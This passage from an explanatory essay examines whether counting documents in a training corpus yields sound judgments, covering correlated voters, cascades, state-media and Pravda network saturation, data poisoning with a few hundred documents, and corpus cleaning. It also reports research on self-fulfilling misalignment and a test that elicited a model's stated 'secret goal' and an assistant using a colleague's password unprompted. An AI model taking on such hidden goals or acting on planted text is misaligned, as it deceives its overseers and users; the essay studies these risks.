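The first three rows look similar at 11 votes. Someone who tested small groups and found that they followed Condorcet's formula would have little warning of what happens at a thousand votes, and a corpus has many more than that.

### Independence against competence

Votes become independent once their common causes are fixed, so one might save Condorcet's theorem by applying it separately to each possible set of common causes. But fixing the causes can take away the voters' competence, which the theorem also requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this problem to a 2008 paper by Dietrich.

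Across all trials, jurors are probably right more often than not, but their verdicts are correlated because they hear the same witnesses. To remove the correlation, one has to consider only trials with exactly the same evidence. In their survey chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks just like the murderer in the security camera footage. In trials of that kind, jurors are nearly always wrong, and those who get it right may not have been paying attention. Votes may therefore be independent within one kind of trial, but there is no guarantee that jurors' competence there is above one half, even though their average competence across many kinds of trial may well be.

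A common compromise is to hold only the right answer fixed, in this case whether the defendant is guilty. This removes one source of correlation. For example, guilt may be easier to recognize than innocence, which would make jurors' errors correlated simply because they are judging the same defendant. But even with the right answer fixed, their votes are still correlated because they saw the same footage and heard the same witnesses.

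The same problem affects claims about text. It is plausible that most authors are right about most questions of access, taking passwords, keys, medical records and borrowed tools together. Most could still be wrong about shared administrator logins, because a popular setup guide may have misled nearly all of them. An assistant that finds a password faces one particular question, and it cannot tell from the general average whether authors tend to get that question wrong.

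Dietrich and Spiekermann give up Condorcet's conclusion about very large groups and prove a weaker theorem. It has two assumptions:

- Votes are independent once the question, the right answer and all the common causes are fixed.
- Competence varies with these circumstances, but is the same for all voters and is more often high than low. A competence of 0.6 must be at least as likely as 0.4, a competence of 0.9 at least as likely as 0.1, and so on for every such pair.

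Under these assumptions, larger groups are still at least as reliable as smaller ones, because Condorcet's formula is symmetric. A group whose members have a competence of 0.6 is right exactly as often as a group of the same size with a competence of 0.4 is wrong, so adding voters helps the first group as much as it hurts the second. If a competence of 0.6 is at least as likely as 0.4, adding voters doesn't reduce the group's overall reliability.

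The probability that a huge group is right no longer approaches 1. It approaches

P(competence > ½) + ½ P(competence = ½)

This is the chance that the circumstances are not misleading, counting neutral ones as half. If the economists' evidence points the right way for 80% of questions and the wrong way for 20%, a panel of any size will be right at most 80% of the time. The example with 0.7 and 0.3 satisfies the assumptions, and its accuracy rises from 62% to 80%. The example with 0.99 and 0.49 violates them, because competence is sometimes 0.49 but never 0.51.

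This theorem seems a better model of a corpus than Condorcet's. It preserves part of the optimists' case, since a thousand authors can be better than one. But going from a thousand authors to a billion adds almost no accuracy unless competence is very close to one half. Raising the limit on accuracy takes better evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann draw the same lesson for democracies, where education and public debate matter a great deal if a crowd is only as good as its evidence, but are nearly pointless if large crowds are infallible anyway.

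Counting the texts doesn't show how high the ceiling is. When a question can be checked from outside, such as whether a bridge will hold, people eventually discover which evidence was misleading. For many moral questions, the check is further reflection by people who grew up with the same influences, so finding the misleading evidence may take generations.

### Cascades

In the examples so far, authors make the same error because they share a source. They can also do so because each one reads those who wrote earlier. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a line of people who choose one after another between two options. Each person has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not why.

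Suppose people choose between two options in turn, seeing all earlier choices, and each person's private evidence independently points to the right option 60% of the time. The first person follows their evidence. The second follows theirs if it agrees with the first person's choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If the first two chose the same option, the third should choose it too, even against their own evidence, because two matching choices outweigh one piece of contrary evidence. The fourth person knows that the third would have copied regardless, so they learn nothing from the third choice and should copy too. The same is true of everyone after that. If the first two chose differently, the third person is in the same position as the first.

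The first two people both choose the right option 48% of the time and the wrong one 28% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases they differ, and the next pair faces the same odds. A cascade therefore ends up on the right option with probability 0.48/(0.48 + 0.28), or about 63%, which is barely better than one person acting alone, even with a million people in line.

Everyone in the line behaves sensibly, and together they have ample evidence to settle the question. If they had all chosen at the same time, the majority would almost certainly have been right. But they choose in sequence, and after the first few choices people stop acting on what they privately know, so later choices don't reveal that evidence.

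On a help forum, the first two answers might recommend signing in as the administrator. A third person has a vague feeling that this is a bad idea but assumes the others know better and recommends the same thing. If later posters do the same, a reader may eventually find fifty matching answers, of which perhaps two reflect independent judgment.

Text has an advantage over the choices in the model because writers can give their reasons. If a post explains that shared logins make it impossible to tell who changed a file, the next person can combine that evidence with their own. Bikhchandani and colleagues also found that cascades are fragile, since everybody knows that they rest on little information. A single well-informed newcomer or an announcement from the software company may reverse one. People would then change what they do, but the fifty old answers might stay online and in the corpus.

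### When the writers of an age are wrong

Moral errors have been widely shared in print. In the decades before the American Civil War, Southern writers defended slavery in books, sermons and newspapers. One collection, *The Pro-Slavery Argument* (1852), contains essays by a judge, a former governor, a novelist and a college president. Each could construct an argument without help, but they quoted the same scripture, lived off the same economy, and wrote for readers who wanted to hear that slavery was just.

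The law also limited who could answer them. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, so the people who knew most about slavery could hardly write about it. In 1835 a mob in Charleston took abolitionist pamphlets from the post office and burned them. Frederick Douglass published an account of life in slavery in 1845, but he had to escape to the North first. Southern presses in the 1850s almost certainly printed far more in favor of slavery than against it.

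The result would have been quite different in Boston or London, where abolitionists had been publishing for decades. Slavery was equally wrong in all three places, so the difference must come from what writers in each place had in common. Comparing text from places with different laws and interests can expose an error that a larger sample from one place would repeat, but only if some of those places got the question right.

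Researchers have recently begun to train language models entirely on old text, which lets them test what a model learns from another period's writing. One of the largest of these models is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared Talkie's moral judgments with those of GPT-5.5, a recent OpenAI model. They turned twelve opinion survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is". Each model completed each sentence 25 times with a verdict and a reason, and the team generally counted the side a model took most often as its judgment.

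The two models gave opposite answers to ten of the twelve questions. The older model described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". It also answered that hitting a misbehaving child was justifiable, though it sometimes gave the opposite answer.

The contrast comes partly from the method. All the questions are contested, and the team drew four of them from a list ranked by how far public opinion has moved. GPT-5.5 often declined to take a side until the team made it choose between two verdicts. Not every disagreement reveals an error in the old text, since informed people still disagree about some of the topics, including capital punishment and euthanasia. Interracial marriage is a much clearer case. The model trained on 260 billion tokens of old text reproduced a prejudice common to the period, and another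 260 billion from the same publishers would probably not have prevented that.

Talkie is also an imperfect record of what people believed. Yakura and colleagues compared its answers with the oldest polls they could find, and the answers were on the same side as the public's for only five of the eight Gallup questions. The polls were taken after 1930, so opinion may have changed by then, and the people who published books and newspapers were never a random sample of the public.

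Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913* that the model can name the US president in 1936, so its training text may extend past its 1930 cutoff. Such leaks should make its answers more modern, so they probably don't explain the old-fashioned ones. Luo and colleagues filtered their own corpus more strictly. It contains 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, and almost 98% of them come from books in Harvard Library's collections. Nearly everything their model learned therefore depends on what one university's librarians chose to acquire and keep.

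The prejudice in old text is not limited to English. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model continued with a stereotype of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger model wrote what looked like a demographic analysis, with invented numbers that contradicted each other. After a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model produced a birth notice. These outputs show that the models had learned the stereotype, but they don't show how often the models would use it, because each prompt was sampled only once and the first already framed Jews as a problem.

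None of these tests covers slavery, and a model trained on text from 1850 might well generate text condemning it if enough of the training text came from abolitionists. But the tests do support the general worry about shared error. People who judge these models can recognize the errors because they live later and have read other things. Someone in 1929 with only the same text could have counted every page without noticing them.

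Today's corpora cover more countries and several centuries, which should help. But most web text is only a few decades old, and its authors may share errors as hard for them to see as these were in 1929.

### How much independence is enough

The optimistic argument does not require perfect independence. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, credits Ladha with showing in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion about large crowds still holds if the average covariance between voters is small enough. Pivato extends this to questions with many possible answers and to other voting rules. With a suitable rule, the crowd still approaches the right answer as long as the average covariance shrinks as the crowd grows, even if average competence declines a little.

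The average correlation is taken over all pairs of authors, so it depends heavily on how many authors each influence reaches. Imagine a million authors in 10,000 circles of 100. Inside a circle the correlation is 0.5, which is very high, but authors in different circles are independent. Each author is correlated with only 99 others, and the effective number of votes is 1,000,000/(1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 19,800. That is a loss of 98%, but with a competence of 0.52, the majority of 19,800 independent votes would almost never be wrong. A correlation of only 0.1 between all pairs would reduce the same million authors to ten effective votes.

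Pivato shows that realistic social connections can satisfy the condition. It can hold when people influence their neighbors in a network, if the network is not too densely connected, and when they revise their views after discussion, if nobody is too influential. A web of many small communities, each with its own habits, might therefore qualify, but one in which everyone reads the same few sites probably wouldn't.

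When correlation is mostly local, it may also help to count groups instead of individuals. Pivato cites a 1986 argument by Owen that an indirect vote, like an electoral college, can be more reliable than a direct one if voters within each group are correlated. For a corpus, this would mean giving the hundreds of tutorials based on one setup guide a single vote. Developers who remove duplicate pages do a crude version of this, but they miss tutorials that describe the same bad practice in new words.

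The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can be equally competent for different reasons, so authors can be diverse in this sense even if none is a better judge than the others. A nurse may refuse to use a colleague's login because of patient confidentiality, an accountant because auditors need to know who approved a payment, and a teenager because a friend once read their messages. A misleading idea about audits would affect the accountant but not the other two. The encyclopedia also mentions the rarer case of negatively correlated votes, where one person tends to be right when another is wrong.

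These results weaken the case from shared error, but they don't refute its main premise. If a language, a legal system or an assumption of the age influences nearly everyone, the average correlation does not shrink as more authors join. Pivato cites 2004 work by Dietrich and List on voters who all draw on a few unreliable sources. Adding voters cannot make the group more reliable than those sources. More documents help when they add people whom the existing influences did not reach, but a corpus can double in size without adding many such people.

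Shared influences are often good, though. Children in very different places learn not to take other people's things without asking, so adults' judgments about whether to use a password they find are highly correlated and mostly right. Because of this correlation, their agreement adds much less to our confidence than the same number of independent judgments would. Whether they are right depends on the teaching they share, which seems sound here.

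## The case from saturation: how propaganda, spam and machine text change the count

Parents teach children to leave other people's things alone without anyone organizing them, but some of the agreement in a corpus exists because one government, company or spammer published the same view many times. Saturation means filling a topic with enough copied, coordinated or machine-written text to change the majority view among documents on that topic. This takes far less text than the size of a modern corpus suggests.

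### What it costs to flip a majority

Suppose N documents address a question and a share p of them give the sound answer. The sound documents then outnumber the unsound ones by pN − (1 − p)N = (2p − 1)N. Anyone who adds that many unsound documents erases the lead. With 1,000 documents and p = 0.7, the lead is 400. Adding 400 copies of the unsound view makes the count 700 to 700, and one more copy gives the unsound view a majority.

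Because p can't exceed 1, a tie never takes more than N added documents, even if every existing document is sound. Reducing the sound share further, to s, takes N(p/s − 1) added documents, so going from 70% to 30% in this example takes about 1,333.

Neither formula includes the size of the whole corpus. 400 documents are 0.00004% of a billion-document corpus, so an auditor measuring the overall share of sound text would see no change.

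The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, publishes an estimated 20,000 articles every 48 hours. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* quotes the estimate, which comes from the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation. The last column below shows how long a publisher working at that pace would need if every article ended up in the corpus, which is a generous assumption.

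| Documents on the question | Share sound | Added documents for a tie | Time at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 16 | 2 minutes |
| 1,000 | 70% | 400 | 1 hour |
| 100,000 | 80% | 60,000 | 6 days |
| 10 million | 95% | 9 million | 2.5 years |

Saturation therefore works poorly against a norm that everybody writes about, such as the rule against stealing, but it takes little text to change the count on a narrow question, such as whether an assistant may use the saved administrator login in one particular accounting program. This can happen without anyone intending harm. The company that sells the program might publish fifty machine-written guides that use the saved login because it makes setup look easy.

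Removing sound documents can erase their majority as effectively as adding unsound ones. In the example with 1,000 documents, a censor who deletes 400 sound documents leaves a tie of 300 to 300, and one who deletes 200 sound documents and publishes 200 unsound ones leaves a tie of 500 to 500.

### Scripted news in Chinese web text

Governments that control their media can do both. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies that followed Chinese state text from newspapers into training data and looked for its effects on models' answers.

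Researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared these with the roughly 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an article that human readers would generally suspect copying.

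About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched the state text, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The comparison is a little uneven because it counts copies of the state text anywhere on the web but only pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the state text still had 12 times as many matches.

Documents that mention soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate, but those that mention politically salient terms, such as the names of leaders and institutions, matched much more often, at rates from 3.28% to 23.98%.

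Even 24% is well short of a majority, but if that whole share is wrong on some question, about 66% of the remaining documents must be sound for sound documents to be a majority overall. This is a worst case, because scripted articles can be accurate, and the team matched wording rather than opinions, so a page that quotes one may be criticizing it.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. The rest came from elsewhere on the web, where a reader or developer could easily take them for the views of unconnected people.

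Companies don't publish what their commercial models trained on, so the team tested five models for traces of the state text. They gave each model the first half of 20-word phrases typical of that text. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they did for common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its training data. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media about similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages, then gave all of them the same post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's politics more favorably to the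 government than the original did almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The unscripted news and the web pages also made the answers more favorable, but by less.

The differences could be large. The original model said yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. After being trained on 64,000 scripted articles, it called China a democratic country, while a version trained on the same number of ordinary web pages still called it an autocracy.

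This experiment's setup made it easier for the articles to shift the model. The training data included hardly any other Chinese text, and the model trained on the articles last, when examples tend to have more influence. The result is good evidence that scripted news can shift a model, but it doesn't show how far scripted news has shifted any commercial model.

Nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a question in Chinese and one to the same question in English, without knowing which was which. They picked the Chinese one as more favorable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would give.

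They then looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. When a country had little press freedom, four models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to describe its government more favorably in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest media, the difference was close to zero or slightly reversed. The pattern held when the team replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, but the team reports replicating the memorization, language and country results with the newest ones available at publication.

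The country comparison is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. People there may, for example, write more respectfully about leaders for reasons that have little to do with the press. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, some harmless, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results together. Nobody can compare a commercial model with a version of itself that never saw the state's text. There is strong evidence that such text is in public training data and can change a model, but weaker evidence about how much of the slant in commercial models comes from it.

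*Friend or Foe?* (2026) warns against guessing a model's slant from where it was built. It tested open models adapted for languages of the former Soviet Union. On Russian-language questions, the model made for Ukrainian users was the worst at resisting Russian disinformation, and the one made for Russian users was the best. The mix of training text, the languages covered and the format of the question mattered more than the model's nominal origin.

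These studies measured political opinions. It is plausible that 6,400 permissive guides to other people's passwords would shift an assistant's conduct in a similar way, but none of the studies tested anything like that.

Institutions with sound advice can influence models in the same way. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules across more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health messaging influences models too. But state media has a practical advantage because it is often free to read and easy to copy, while many independent newspapers charge for access and some are suing to keep their articles out of training data. Articles that paywalls or lawsuits keep out can't offset state media in the count.

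### Text written by machines

Until recently, saturating a topic required people to write or at least copy the text. Language models have made this much cheaper. Publishers have also used them to fill the web with text, mostly with no political aim.

For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program over almost half a million English pages from Common Crawl. In a sample of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among the pages published since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, over a third did.

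*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive to sample websites by the date they first appeared. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. The AI share in both studies includes text that a person drafted and a model heavily edited, so it doesn't measure how much of the web no human wrote.

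Detectors also make mistakes. In early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, Pew's detector flagged about 1.1% of .com pages, and most of those were presumably false alarms. The rise to 9.4% in early 2026 is clearly real, but the rates for .edu and .gov pages, about 1% or less, could be mostly false alarms.

Machine text is not obviously less accurate than human text. When Dolezal and colleagues checked samples from 33 months, the months with more machine text did not have significantly more false statements, and the correlation was slightly negative. With so few months, the test could have missed a modest effect, but it should have detected a large one. Three-quarters of the US adults they surveyed nevertheless believed that the spread of machine text was exposing them to more falsehoods.

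The larger problem is that this text adds little independent judgment. Suppose 10,000 office managers ask the same assistant for a page of advice on shared logins and post whatever comes back. Like the tutorials based on one setup guide, these pages contain a single judgment, in this case the model's. If each manager had instead decided what to recommend and used the assistant only to word it, the pages would contain the managers' own judgments, though they might sound just as similar.

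Using several models helps only a little. If five models each get four out of five questions right, independently of one another, their majority is right 94% of the time, however much text each one writes. Real models learned from much the same text, so five of them probably amount to fewer than five independent votes.

Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated or AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were. This fits the worry, but similarity in meaning is a loose proxy, because two pages can be about the same subject and disagree. The study did not measure whether machine-written pages make the same mistakes.

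Machine text can also make an existing majority look stronger than it is. Suppose 60% of 1,000 documents favor one answer, and a model writes 500 more. If the model reproduces the split, the share stays at 60%. If post-training has taught it to give the most common answer every time, all 500 favor that answer, and the share rises to 73%. The lead grows from 200 documents to 700 although nobody has learned anything new about the question, and the majority becomes harder to overturn whether or not it is right.

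### Spam and repeated pages

Some publishers fill pages with popular phrases to attract visitors from search engines, without caring what readers believe or models learn. Crawlers collect this spam along with everything else.

Traces of spam are visible in the vocabulary of OpenAI's models. Before training, developers usually build the list of tokens by merging characters that often occur together, so a long phrase gets its own token only if it is very common in the text they use to build the list. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) examined the vocabulary that GPT-4o and several related models share, and found that more than 40% of the Chinese tokens longer than two characters referred to pornography or online gambling. The study also estimated, from the position of one performer's name in the list, that around 0.5% of the web pages in GPT-4o's training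 data were related to that person.

Few of these pages contain a view on safe conduct, but they show how poorly frequency in text can reflect what people think. That vocabulary, for example, doesn't mean that Chinese speakers spend two-fifths of their time discussing gambling and pornography.

An ordinary page can also enter a corpus many times. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, describes an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived the article at least 17 times in 2023. Given its opening sentence, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B produced the rest almost word for word.

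Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian campaign known as Doppelgänger. Despite that volume, the model reproduced none of the text that the researchers tried. Meta, which makes Llama, may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorizing them, since models memorize only a small part of their training data. A test of this kind can show that a text was in the training data, but not that it was absent.

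### The Pravda network in training data

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence language models by saturating the web. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), writing for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and aimed them more at chatbots than at human readers. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming. The articles could enter a training corpus and influence what a model learns, or a chatbot could find them when it searches the web to answer a question. Much of the argument about the network comes from treating evidence of one of these effects as evidence of the other.

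DFRLab found 37 of the network's English articles in Common Crawl, a source of training data, in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of the archive, whose monthly releases each hold about two billion items. By the arithmetic above, though, 40,000 documents could erase a lead of 400 on each of a hundred questions. The network spreads its articles over many more stories than that, but some of those stories have almost no other coverage.

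DFRLab predicts that the articles will "almost certainly skew" future models. It could not check whether any model had already learned from the articles, because the model it tested had a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before the network published most of them. DFRLab also mentions an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models with up to 13 billion parameters, which would mean that an attacker does not need a majority of the training text.

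Whether propaganda enters a corpus can depend on how its websites happen to be built. The Pravda sites provide a list of their pages that crawlers can easily follow. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media, built many of its sites so that the text appears only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl does not run scripts, so it archived empty pages from those sites.

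### The Pravda network in live search

Far more research covers the answers that chatbots give, usually with web search available. The results seem to conflict.

NewsGuard reported in 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study from later that year, criticized the report for not releasing its full question list, for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and for grouping claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. The study tested four chatbots on 13 questions, asked repeatedly and from two countries. Of 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, often while warning that the claim was unverified or disputed.

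Nearly all of the citations came in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The study concluded that the cause was data voids, or topics with little reliable coverage, rather than grooming. But the two explanations are compatible, because a data void is a topic with a very small N, where a handful of articles is enough to make a majority. A propagandist can look for such topics or create them by inventing a story that nobody else has reason to cover. Lawfare gives the example of false claims that Ukraine's president had used stolen aid to buy a hotel and casino in Cyprus, a villa in Tuscany and a yacht. Few other pages discuss who owns them, and several chatbots repeated the claims as fact.

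Three audits from 2026 cover more recent models. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test, run with NewsGuard, that used 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Ordinary search results left a false story unchallenged more often than the chatbots did.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) tested only topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly mention. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%, including answers that named the source and added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

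The largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), is also the most reassuring. It put 6,000 automatically generated questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda itself, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

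| Audit | Questions about | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Pravda claims | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Pravda claims, mostly obscure | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| NPR | False stories from three states | Failing to debunk clearly | About 25% |
| GDI | Topics with hardly any mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | About 70% |
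| Greene and Shapiro | Propaganda themes and news on Ukraine | Agreeing with the narrative | Under 10% |

The two preceding columns probably account for much of the spread in the last column. Reliable reporting on the war in Ukraine as a whole is plentiful, so the network's articles make little difference there, but they may be the only articles on whether Russian forces have captured a particular village. The network poses little risk to someone who asks ordinary questions about the war, but the average doesn't show the risk on topics with little coverage, which are the easiest to saturate.

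None of these audits shows that Pravda articles have changed a model through training. A chatbot's answer can draw on both what it learned in training and what it has just looked up, and the audits did not separate the two. The remedy depends on the source, because a developer can block a website from search results today but, according to DFRLab, may have to retrain a model to remove the site's influence from it.

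Blocking sites may not do much to improve the answers, either. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. The same claims may have reached the model through sites that weren't on the list, but the sample is too small to rule out a benefit from blocking.

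### What cleaning a corpus can do

Developers clean training data before they use it, which raises the price of a majority. Suppose a filter removes a share d of the planted documents and a share f of all the others, sound and unsound alike. The number of planted documents needed for a tie becomes

(2p − 1)N(1 − f)/(1 − d)

Filtering helps only to the extent that it removes planted text at a higher rate than other text. In the example with a lead of 400, a filter that catches 90% of planted documents and nothing else raises the number of planted documents needed to cancel the lead from 400 to 4,000, which the Pravda network publishes in less than ten hours. If the filter also removes 10% of the other documents, the number needed is 3,600. If it removes both kinds at the same rate, the number stays at 400, however much text it removes.

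Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, relies on copies looking alike. It should catch an article that a crawler saved 17 times. But Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million matches in CulturaX after it had been cleaned and deduplicated. The Pravda network automatically translates its articles for dozens of sites, and a program that compares wording won't match a Polish version to a French one. A language model can also produce a thousand versions of the same argument with few phrases in common.

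Deduplication also assumes that the number of copies carries no information, but sometimes it does. Suppose 500 of the 700 sound pages in the example are reposts of one well-written warning about passwords. If the 300 unsound pages are all worded differently, removing the repeats leaves 201 sound pages against 300 unsound ones. That is the right result if people reposted the warning without thinking, but not if each of them compared it with their own experience and agreed.

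Quality filters usually keep text that resembles good writing, so they catch unsound text only when it is badly written. They remove much spam this way, but they do little to stop text from state news agencies, which employ professional editors, or from language models, which write fluently about anything. Even routine advertising gets through. DFRLab found that Llama 3.1 had memorized the phone numbers in announcements by public relations firms linked to Glassbridge.

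A developer could discard all text that looks machine-written. That would limit the influence of a few models on the count, but if Dolezal and colleagues are right about accuracy, it would also remove much correct text. They note that detection is reliable for now but fails on very short passages and may get worse.

Giving more weight to trusted sources assumes that somebody can identify them and that propagandists can't publish there. Suppose 100 of the 700 sound pages are on trusted sites, no unsound pages are, and each trusted page counts ten times. The sound side's lead grows from 400 to 1,300. To force a tie, an attacker who previously needed 400 pages of any kind would now need 1,300 on ordinary websites, but only 130 on trusted ones.

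Propaganda does get into trusted sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles often cited the network's sites as sources. It is also hard to find a rule for which sites to trust that works everywhere. Favoring government sites might reduce machine-written text, since Pew found very little of it on .gov pages, but it would also multiply the official documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX. About 1.65% of documents there come from government and court sites, roughly 41 times as many as from Wikipedia.

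Blocking known propaganda sites is simpler, but it would have missed most of the text that Waight and colleagues found, since 88% of it was not on known government or news domains. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes excluding blacklisted sites in every language, including the Pravda network, and also filtering Russian-language text by topic. The developers' reason is that Russian law suppresses other views on these topics, so the apparent agreement does not come from "organic societal consensus". They believe nobody had done this before when training a language model.

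Filtering by topic doesn't require tracing each page to its source, so it can catch copies that a list of sites would miss. But it can also remove what Russian-speaking critics of the government write from abroad. The developers also have to decide which topics a government has captured. I think that decision is well founded in this case, but it depends on knowledge of Russian law and politics, which they couldn't have got by counting documents.

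The remaining defense is to add accurate text, which can easily correct a model's answers on topics where false text easily changed them. NPR mentions research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others suggesting that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. But fact-checkers can only respond to claims they know about. For example, one of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It had not, but newspapers had no reason to say so until Russian state media reported that it had.

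## The case from relevance: which text bears on what an AI does

A chatbot's answer about Volnoye depends on the few pages in its training data that mention Volnoye, no matter how many other pages there are. Some researchers think a chatbot's behavior depends on its training data in much the same way. In their view, a language model predicts what a particular character would do in a particular situation, and most of the training data has little bearing on that. A few thousand stories about AI systems may therefore influence an assistant more than everything written about considerate colleagues.

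### Conduct depends on context and character

If a base model has to continue the sentence "The burglar found a password taped to the monitor and", the burglar will probably log in. If the sentence is about a nun, she probably won't. The corpus is the same in both cases, and so is its overall balance of opinion on passwords. One can write the prediction as an average over the characters that the text might be about:

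P(act | situation) = Σ P(character | situation) × P(act | character, situation)

The first factor is the probability that a certain kind of character is acting, given the text so far. The second is the probability that such a character would take the action in question. The number of documents on each side affects the prediction only through these two factors.

Imagine a corpus with 10,000 passages about office workers who come across a colleague's password and 100 stories about AI systems that do. In 90% of the passages the worker asks before using it, but the AI asks in only 30% of the stories. If every text counts equally, 89% favor asking. Now let w be the weight that the model gives to the AI stories when it predicts what an AI assistant will do. The probability that the assistant uses the password is

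0.7w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.6w

At w = 0.01, which is roughly the stories' share of the texts, the probability that the assistant uses the password is about 11%. At w = 0.5 it is 40%, and when w is above two-thirds the assistant is more likely to use the password than to ask. A weight that high requires each story to count more than 200 times as much as a passage about an office worker. This is possible, because a sentence such as "You are an AI assistant" is strong evidence that the character is not an office worker. But an assistant that answers email and updates sales reports is doing an office worker's job, so the weight could also be low, and only experiments can determine which is right.

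### What kind of character an assistant resembles

Evidence from Marks and colleagues suggests that AI assistants resemble both people and fictional machines. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

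Other behavior seems to come from stories about AI. In one test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its "secret goal", and the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips. An AI obsessed with paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal. But the opening words strongly pushed the model toward playing a villain, so the test shows which story it could draw on but not how often it would do so unprompted.

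The evidence from measurements inside models is also mixed. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lu and others, which found that a model's internal activity when it acts as the assistant is similar to its activity for helpful human professionals, and that this pattern exists before post-training. Other researchers found that patterns related to chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa, and to computer-controlled video game characters, are often active in the same conversations.

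A text can influence how an AI assistant behaves without giving examples of that behavior. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and others trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model wrote in German when told to respond as Pangolin. An essay predicting that AI systems will lie to their makers might affect a model in the same way, even if its author meant it as a warning.

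Researchers worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, a term from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner. In this scenario, a model learns from human text that AIs deceive people and seize power, developers tell it that it is an AI, and it then behaves the way the text describes.

### Pretraining on good and bad AIs

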